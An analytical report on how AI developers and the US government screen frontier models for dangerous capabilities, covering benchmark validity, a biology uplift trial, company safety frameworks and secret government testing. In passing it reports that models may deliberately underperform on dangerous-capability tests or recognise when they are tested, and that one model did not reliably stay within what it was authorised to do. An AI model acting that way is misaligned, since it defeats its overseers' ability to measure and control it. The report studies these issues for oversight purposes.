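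A mismatched proxy can produce a false alarm, if a model does well on the quiz but can't help anyone in the lab, or a false pass, if the quiz covers one route to a weapon and the model is good at another. For instance, a test of whether a model can write out a protocol from memory would miss a model that recalls protocols poorly but can search the literature and order supplies.

The problem extends well beyond biology. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with 29 expert reviewers. They found recurring problems in how benchmark developers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers, and concluded that these problems undermine claims based on the results.

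### A laboratory check on written biology tests

The best check so far on what written biology tests predict is the 153-person trial that CSIS cited. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants were mostly undergraduates and had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

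Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocol and no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour course in using language models. Staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was completing all three central tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the people with AI models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) completed all three.

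Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their scores on written tests, including ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test. Leading models already outscored experts on such tests, so a screening evaluation would probably have flagged them. As a warning about novices in the summer of 2025, the flag would have looked largely like a false alarm.

The group with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and did so about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with models. The 95% range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest reduction and a substantial increase.

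Better test scores didn't lead to more finished viruses. One reason is that the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the DNA task. Another is that expert-written test questions use the right technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. But 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, so people with more practice might have got more out of the same systems.

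The trial also shows that a full assessment can have low statistical power. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

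Suppose an assessor treated a doubling of a novice's odds as dangerous but cleared any model for which a trial like this one found no significant difference. The assessor would miss about 64% of the models that doubled those odds. If the assessment caught only 36% of these models, rather than the 95% assumed earlier, the screen and assessment together would catch about 32% (0.90 × 0.36). Headlines tend to report "no significant difference", but a careful assessor would look at the whole range of plausible effects and hesitate to clear the model.

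Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks, and tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell such models, was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board, though funders had no authority over the study's design.

The trial's bigger limitation for screening is that it gave novices only models that score high on written biology tests. The results suggest that a high score can overstate the danger, but they don't show that a low score means a model is safe.

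### Contamination and saturation

A test is contaminated if the model has already seen the questions or answers, usually in its training data. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, treats this as a problem for any fixed bank of questions and recommends tracking where the questions came from before interpreting a score as a measure of capability.

Contamination inflates scores. In a capability screen, a high score leads to further study, so contamination usually causes a false alarm, which is less harmful than a false pass. But it can cause a false pass when a developer compares a new model with an old one. If only the old model had memorised some of the answers, the new one would look weaker than it is. Memorisation can also cause a false pass in tests of refusal, where a high score counts in the model's favour.

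Leaked answers can have little effect on a score. In its revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected a result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, after flagging 11 cases in which the model reached the answer in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Losing three answers hardly matters on a large benchmark, but it would lower the score on a 40-question biology screen by 7.5 percentage points.

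Saturation also makes it harder to compare models. If the old model scores 97% and the new one 98%, a developer could clear the new one by arguing that little has changed, even if it is far better at tasks harder than those on the test.

Harder tests don't remove the problem unless somebody decides in advance what result would count as dangerous. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), thezvi quoted biology results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 from an exercise with teams of experts. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached its next biology threshold. Thezvi agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the answer. The question is reasonable because a rise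 from 8.4 days to 15 could support the conclusion that the model had reached the threshold or that it hadn't.

### Models that recognise a test

Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which can make a result too reassuring or too alarming. A study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. OpenAI does not give the size of this difference. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

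The worry with a capability screen is that a model will underperform on it. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models could underperform on dangerous-capability tests, either on human instructions or by their own choice, and that they may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. METR (2026) raised a related doubt in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had already missed some minor misbehaviour.

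### Anthropic's advice on building evaluations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The post covers tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it gives harmful help when asked, and explicitly excludes tests of specific capabilities. It therefore applies most directly to safeguard evaluations, but much of its advice also applies to capability screens.

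Anthropic wants developers to define what they are measuring before they start, and to have measurement specialists work with subject experts. Its example of a poor measure is the refusal rate. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that a model refusing every question about suicide would score well while abandoning people in a crisis. The company recommends counting unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, which in screening terms means reporting both specificity and sensitivity.

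It also recommends testing whole conversations. A person running a romance scam might claim to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and no single question would look harmful. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has a second model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, and fails the tested model if it gives even one inappropriate reply. A simulated user is much closer to how an attacker works than a fixed list of questions, and failing a model for one bad reply is stricter than averaging over replies. The company also advises using new and varied questions to limit contamination.

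Many developers use AI models to grade the answers, and Anthropic wants them to check these graders against human experts. A grader may give higher marks to long answers or to answers from its own company's models, or mark an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow. Grader errors limit how sensitive a screen can be. If the grader misses a fifth of the successful attempts at a dangerous task, the score will be a fifth too low, however well the testers elicited the model's abilities.

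Finally, Anthropic asks developers to document their set-up so that others can repeat the test, and to report statistical uncertainty. For the model that failed all 60 attempts, a developer would publish the 5% upper bound on its success rate alongside the observed rate of zero.

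## How developers use screens in release decisions

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a framework for deciding whether a new model is safe to release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use quick tests and preset warning levels to decide how much study a model needs. Anthropic had a similar first step until February 2026, when it switched to reports every few months on all its public models. All three companies have usually responded to a worrying result by strengthening safeguards and then releasing the model.

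### OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model can meaningfully help a novice make a known threat, while a Critical one can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment.

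Before a release, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations, on every model that its framework covers. It sets cut-offs for these tests in advance, called "indicative thresholds". Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best tools available, but OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The scores go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

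If no score reaches its cut-off, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside assessment. If it finds that the model has crossed a capability threshold, it recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

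The cut-offs don't bind the group. It can order a deep dive on a model with low scores, and it can clear a model with a high score if, say, the test turns out to be badly designed. Some discretion is sensible because tests are sometimes flawed, but it means that an outsider who knew every score and cut-off still couldn't predict the decision.

OpenAI adopted automated tests partly because it was releasing models more often. When it announced the framework, it explained that it could now improve models without always doing a major new training run, so the tests had to keep up. Deep dives are meant to check periodically that the automated tests work, but the framework doesn't say how often.

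Some models may not need the automated tests. The framework applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but it covers minor updates and smaller derived models only if their abilities have increased unexpectedly. A model derived from one already judged below High ordinarily needs no new safety measures. This is reasonable for a compressed copy of a weak model, but it relies on someone noticing an unexpected increase without running the tests that would reveal it.

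### Anthropic's two stages and their replacement

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, had two stages. In the preliminary assessment, staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two things was enough:

- **A large gain on automated tests.** The model had at least four times the "effective compute" in risky fields. In other words, it had improved as much as the older model would have if Anthropic had trained it with four times the computing power.
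- **Six months of other improvements.** Fine-tuning, prompting and tools get better over time, and Anthropic had no good measure of their combined effect, so it used the calendar.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. For any other model, the policy said that "no further testing is necessary".

The preliminary assessment measured how much a model had changed, so a pass meant only that the model was close to one Anthropic had already studied. But Anthropic compared each new model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, so small differences couldn't add up unchecked, as they can under the 510(k) process. Suppose it released two models in a row, each with 2.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The first would pass. The second would have 6.25 times the effective compute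 of the last comprehensively assessed model, so it would get a comprehensive assessment.

The comprehensive assessment was supposed to take about a month. Anthropic had to make a convincing case that it had mapped the likely routes to catastrophe, and then provide strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers had to use a version without safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with better tools and prompts. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

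All this went into a report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision. If they weren't satisfied that the model was far enough below a capability threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. The model would then need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a stronger set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights.

For automated AI research, Anthropic used a screen that took much less work. The lower of its two capability thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic treated it as below the threshold. This left a wide safety margin for weak models, but that margin seems to have disappeared by early 2026. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was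 below the threshold but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

Anthropic's first policy required a new round of testing every three months, which led teams to prioritise finishing evaluations over improving them, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. In a review of that first year, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have greatly underestimated the models' capabilities as a result. OpenAI dealt with the same conflict between speed and depth by automating its tests.

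#### Version 3.0 and after

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0 in February 2026. The policy, now at version 3.4, no longer contains the preliminary and comprehensive stages. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

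"Significantly more capable" resembles the old "notably more capable", but Anthropic no longer attaches a number to it. The company also no longer lists in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it says the field is moving too fast. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. In its own reports, it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

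Version 3 is more thorough in one respect. Under version 2.2, a model that passed the preliminary assessment needed no further testing. Now every public model gets at least some analysis in the next Risk Report, though similar models can share an analysis. But the report may come out months after the model, too late to affect the original release decision.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide. Version 2.2 required them to share a decision to deploy with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, before going ahead. Under version 3.4, they normally share their decisions with both bodies after approving a Risk Report, but both bodies must approve the report if its argument relies heavily on risks that other companies' models already pose.

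The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, was cautiously favourable. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, and that the value of the change depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react. That seems fair, but outsiders could learn much more from version 2.2 about what would force Anthropic to retest a model and what would happen if the tests were inconclusive.

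### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model gets a "critical capability assessment" before its first external release, though low-risk releases, such as access for a few trusted testers, may be exempt. The quickest tests apply mainly to later versions of the same model. After each round of additional training, staff look at the new version's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and may also run "light-weight" versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities.

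The new version needs another critical capability assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or much better performance and Google also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Benchmark scores can't settle whether those reasons still hold, so Google has to use its judgement. A much more capable version could therefore skip the assessment if Google judged that its original reasons held up.

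The assessment relies on "early warning evaluations", in which testers estimate how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level. This is Google's main kind of capability threshold, the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets a lower alert threshold to get a warning before a model reaches the critical level. The alert threshold can take account of expert opinion as well as test scores.

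When a Google model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, consulting internal and external experts as needed, and draw up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards. But if staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold the model has just reached.

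In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which are capability thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". A model that reaches one may need safeguards even if it is far from a critical level. An alert threshold, by contrast, marks the point at which a model may be approaching a severe danger. Google has set two tracked levels so far, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and one for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act without being noticed and to understand its own circumstances.

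*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, welcomes the tracked levels because they lead Google to manage risks earlier. For weapons, the tracked and critical levels differ only in whether the harm is significant or severe, and the commentary criticises Google for not explaining that distinction. It also points out that the framework doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

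Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model that reaches neither kind of level poses an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute substantially to serious harm. On paper, a pass is therefore sufficient. A new frontier model is assessed with early warning evaluations, which provide much more evidence than a comparison of benchmark scores, but a later version may pass on that comparison alone.

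### Meta, xAI and differences in rigour

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve company frameworks that existed in December 2025. In Meta's framework, thresholds depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could end in catastrophe. If a model reached the critical level and Meta couldn't reduce the risk, the company would stop development. The lower levels, high and moderate, were for models that gave an attacker less help.

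xAI relied more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most other companies did. This should make its decisions easier to check, since anyone can compare a published score with a published limit. But METR doesn't list xAI among the seven companies that planned to draw out their models' full capabilities during testing, or among the nine that specified when or how often they would test. A precise limit is of little use if the testers don't try hard to get the model to exceed it.

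Nine of the twelve companies, including Meta and xAI, had conditions for halting a release. Eight had conditions for halting development, and xAI wasn't one of them.

The frameworks also score poorly as commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores partly reflect how young the field is, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The ratings predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework.

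Several of the weaknesses directly affect release decisions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and it often wasn't clear who had the final say. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median score was zero. The study rated only what the companies had written down, so a score could understate or overstate how careful a company is in practice.

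### Models that nobody could clear

Since 2025, developers have sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without establishing that it had. This is called precautionary classification, and developers usually do it because they could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

| Model | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google judged it below the critical level | Release |
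| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had reached its threshold for helping people with basic training make weapons | Release with ASL-3 protections |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | OpenAI couldn't rule out High capability in biology | Release with the safeguards for a High model |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution | Release with the safeguards for a High model |
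| GPT-6 Astra (August to September 2026) | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, then classified it as Critical | Release with restricted cyber abilities |

The Gemini case most resembles ordinary screening, because closer study cleared the model. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic followed the rule in version 2.2 that a model it couldn't clear should get the stronger protections. OpenAI's framework has no such rule, but its Safety Advisory Group has the discretion to reach the same result. OpenAI did so for ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks using a web browser and other tools.

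There is a good argument for precautionary classification. Proving that a model is dangerous can take months, and even the 153-person laboratory trial could easily have missed a real effect. A company that releases models without extra safeguards whenever it is 80% sure they are below a threshold would be wrong about one time in five, and might discover the mistake only when someone uses a model in an attack.

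Precautionary safeguards have drawbacks too. Filters that block dangerous biology also block some legitimate biologists, who may never learn whether the restrictions were necessary. And once a developer has decided to add safeguards anyway, it has less reason to fund a full assessment, so a screening result that should prompt closer study can lead straight to safeguards without anyone finding out how dangerous the model was.

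It also works only while stronger protections are ready to apply. After a company has treated its leading models as High for a year, it learns very little about the next one from a test for High, and the difficult decisions are about the next threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 under a policy with two levels for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic defines the lower level as significantly helping people with a basic technical background make weapons that already exist. At the upper level, a model could replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to create a new weapon.

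Anthropic's plan for the lower level is to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, so a quick test for that level would probably change little for a model like Opus 5.5. The upper level calls for protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses. Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, which did better than Opus 5.5 in the exercise with teams of experts, hadn't reached the next biology threshold, so Opus 5.5 was presumably below the upper level too. The evidence for the upper level came from that exercise rather than from a quick test.

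### When a bad result stops a release

On paper, a bad result can stop a release. Under its framework, OpenAI can't release a model rated High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

GPT-6 Astra became a test case for this stricter rule. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported that internal evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems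 without human help.

Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The initial warning, which came 27 days before the release began, changed how OpenAI handled the model and who could use its most dangerous abilities, but it didn't prevent the release. The framework allowed further development only if OpenAI had by then worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs, which it had not done when it wrote the framework in 2025.

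In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This was a failure of alignment, meaning the model did not behave as its developer intended, and a capability screen would not have tested for it.

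The difference in outcome makes some sense. If a model could help a criminal break into a bank, its developer can block those requests or give the full version only to people it trusts. These measures do much less about a model that oversteps its instructions while working for an honest user. The developer can monitor such a model and limit its permissions, but that also makes it much less useful. One shelved release doesn't establish a pattern, though, and companies may delay or abandon other models without the public hearing about it.

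In the cases on record, when a model has failed a capability screen, its release has mostly come to depend on whether the safeguards are good enough. There is no clear standard for deciding that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI generally doesn't state how confident it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's advisory group decides case by case whether safeguards are sufficient, considering the evidence on them and the risk that other companies' models already pose. A developer with a strict capability cut-off could therefore still release almost everything if it set a low bar for safeguards.

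### Deeper study after a pass

Nobody appears to have published how many models received a full assessment after passing a screen. None of the three companies' frameworks requires a full assessment for every model that passes.

At least one passing model did get deeper study. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of several abilities, including offensive hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. OpenAI described these assessments as a supplement to the evaluations in its framework. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity six months later, with GPT-5.3-Codex, so it must have judged GPT-5 to be below that threshold when outsiders tested its hacking skills.

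GPT-5 was a flagship, and a company has more reason to pay for outside scrutiny of its most capable and visible model. Updates, smaller versions and derivatives of models that have already passed are the most likely to be released after only a light check. Most of them are probably harmless. But an error in the original assessment would carry over to all of them, and under these frameworks a developer may have no reason to reassess them until one shows an unexpected jump in ability.

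## Government testing in the United States

The US government tests frontier models before release under two arrangements, both voluntary. A small centre in the Commerce Department has tested models by agreement with their developers since the Biden administration. An executive order of June 2026 added the second, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) helps decide which models are so good at hacking that the government should see them early.

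Neither arrangement gives the government formal authority to stop a release. But that month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Critics concluded that the government now effectively licenses frontier AI. They may be right about the government's power, but there is little evidence that a screening test led to either decision.

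### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence."

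Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

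Developers "frequently" give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, which keeps refusals from lowering the scores. The announcement doesn't list these models, and others may have been tested with full safeguards.

The announcement also doesn't mention any score that would trigger action. The agreements support sharing information and "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that learns of a dangerous ability can fix the problem, add safeguards or launch anyway. Some of the 40 evaluations may have served as screens by changing a developer's plans, but nothing in the announcement shows that any did.

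Coverage was also incomplete. Meta had no agreement in May, and in late June the White House was still urging it to submit its models, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't provided for public transparency about the tests. The Commerce Department removed the part of its website about the three new agreements the same month it announced them, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it gave no explanation.

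### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of it is about protecting government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities from AI-assisted hacking. Section 3 gave officials until 1 August to set up a scheme for testing new models.

#### The classified benchmark

Under section 3(a) of the order, a group of agencies that includes the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark is therefore a screening evaluation with the threshold as its cut-off. The order doesn't give a number for the threshold, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that it doesn't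 define a covered frontier model in any other way.

Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training a model on its questions, but outsiders then can't estimate how many dangerous models the test would miss or find out how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's abilities. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so even the developer has no guarantee of seeing them.

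The benchmark also covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at virology would fall below the cut-off, and only the developer's own screens and the Commerce Department's voluntary tests might detect the danger.

#### The designation

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Grammatically, "such a determination" refers to the choice of threshold, but it could also cover the verdict on each model. The broader reading makes more sense, because otherwise the order names nobody to judge individual models.

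Under section 3(b), the voluntary framework lets developers "engage" the government to find out whether a model under development meets the designation. Because the developer starts the process, a company that doesn't ask may never find out through this framework.

#### Up to 30 days of access

Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

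The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although people often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's access could start on 1 September, two months before the public launch. A developer that doesn't plan a release to trusted partners has no such date to count from.

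Thirty days is long by recent standards and slightly more than the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice. But the European figure is a minimum and the American one is a maximum, so a company could offer the government a week and still follow the framework described in the order.

The order doesn't say what the government should do with its access. It doesn't require a full assessment of a covered model or connect any result to safeguards or a delay. It does let the government help choose the trusted partners, in order to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". This seems meant to give defenders a head start, so that a utility can use the new model to find and patch its own weaknesses before criminals get it. That's a sensible use for a cyber screen, since hospitals and banks can often repair the flaws a model finds. But a model above the cut-off still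 goes to more people, in a controlled order, without anyone having to decide whether it is safe to release.

#### No licensing requirement

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause doesn't forbid officials to restrict a model under another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority. Section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a company couldn't sue under the order if it thought officials were ignoring section 3(c).

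### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but the White House wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went over the framework with the industry. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the administration planned to give the details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

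The companies in those discussions included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Meta, Google and Nvidia among those who can see the details, so Meta had apparently joined in some form by then. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) describes the tests as assessments of models' offensive hacking abilities, which matches the order.

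The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Adam Conner of the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress listed some basic unknowns in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written for the legal site Lawfare. They include which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last of these matters a good deal to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests many of the same models.

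The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights on their own servers, but the White House has published nothing to confirm this. If the report is accurate, the framework leaves out open-weight releases, which are the hardest to undo. A low score would also matter less to a company that planned to publish its weights, because the government wouldn't screen that release.

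Secrecy makes the framework's effects hard to see. If a participating company launches a new model on schedule, the model may have scored below the cut-off, scored above it and gone through the 30 days quietly, or never been submitted. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith". That objection applies to the government's tests as well as the companies' own.

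### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and at first gave it only to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for security flaws. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that Anthropic released a public version with more guardrails in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to the Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Export controls normally restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners, so complying can be very hard when anyone can open the product in a browser.

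The government was clearly worried about hacking. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities". But that worry does not show that a test result triggered the decision. The classified benchmark can hardly have been the trigger, since the order calling for it was ten days old and the deadline was still seven weeks away.

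CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and officials briefed Chris Fall, the centre's director at the time, on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the outcome. It describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House official kept pushing for terms closer to Sacks's views.

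This account is hedged and relies partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting. A classified test could also have mattered without the public learning of it. Another motive is possible too, since the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and wanted to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Conner discusses that fight in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

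The best-supported conclusion is that fear of the models' hacking abilities started the process and politics strongly influenced how it went. No public evidence shows that a particular score decided the outcome.

### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand and was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. According to Conner, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

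The restriction lasted 12 days, and both the request and the approval came before the framework's deadline. Officials were in effect already using the order's idea of trusted partners, and OpenAI had given them the partners' names, but the benchmark for deciding which models needed such treatment was not finished.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention a failed test or a cut-off. Transformer says that CAISI was only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving the model. It also points out that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. This is only weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, because it may have reported its findings privately, but it means outsiders can't trace the delay to anything CAISI found.

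The public record doesn't establish the reason for the delay. The demonstration may have alarmed officials, which would make capability the reason even though no formal screen was involved. They may also have wanted to give the trusted partners time to patch their systems. Or, after the Anthropic episode, perhaps nobody in the administration wanted to be responsible for letting the next powerful model through.

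### Whether this amounts to licensing

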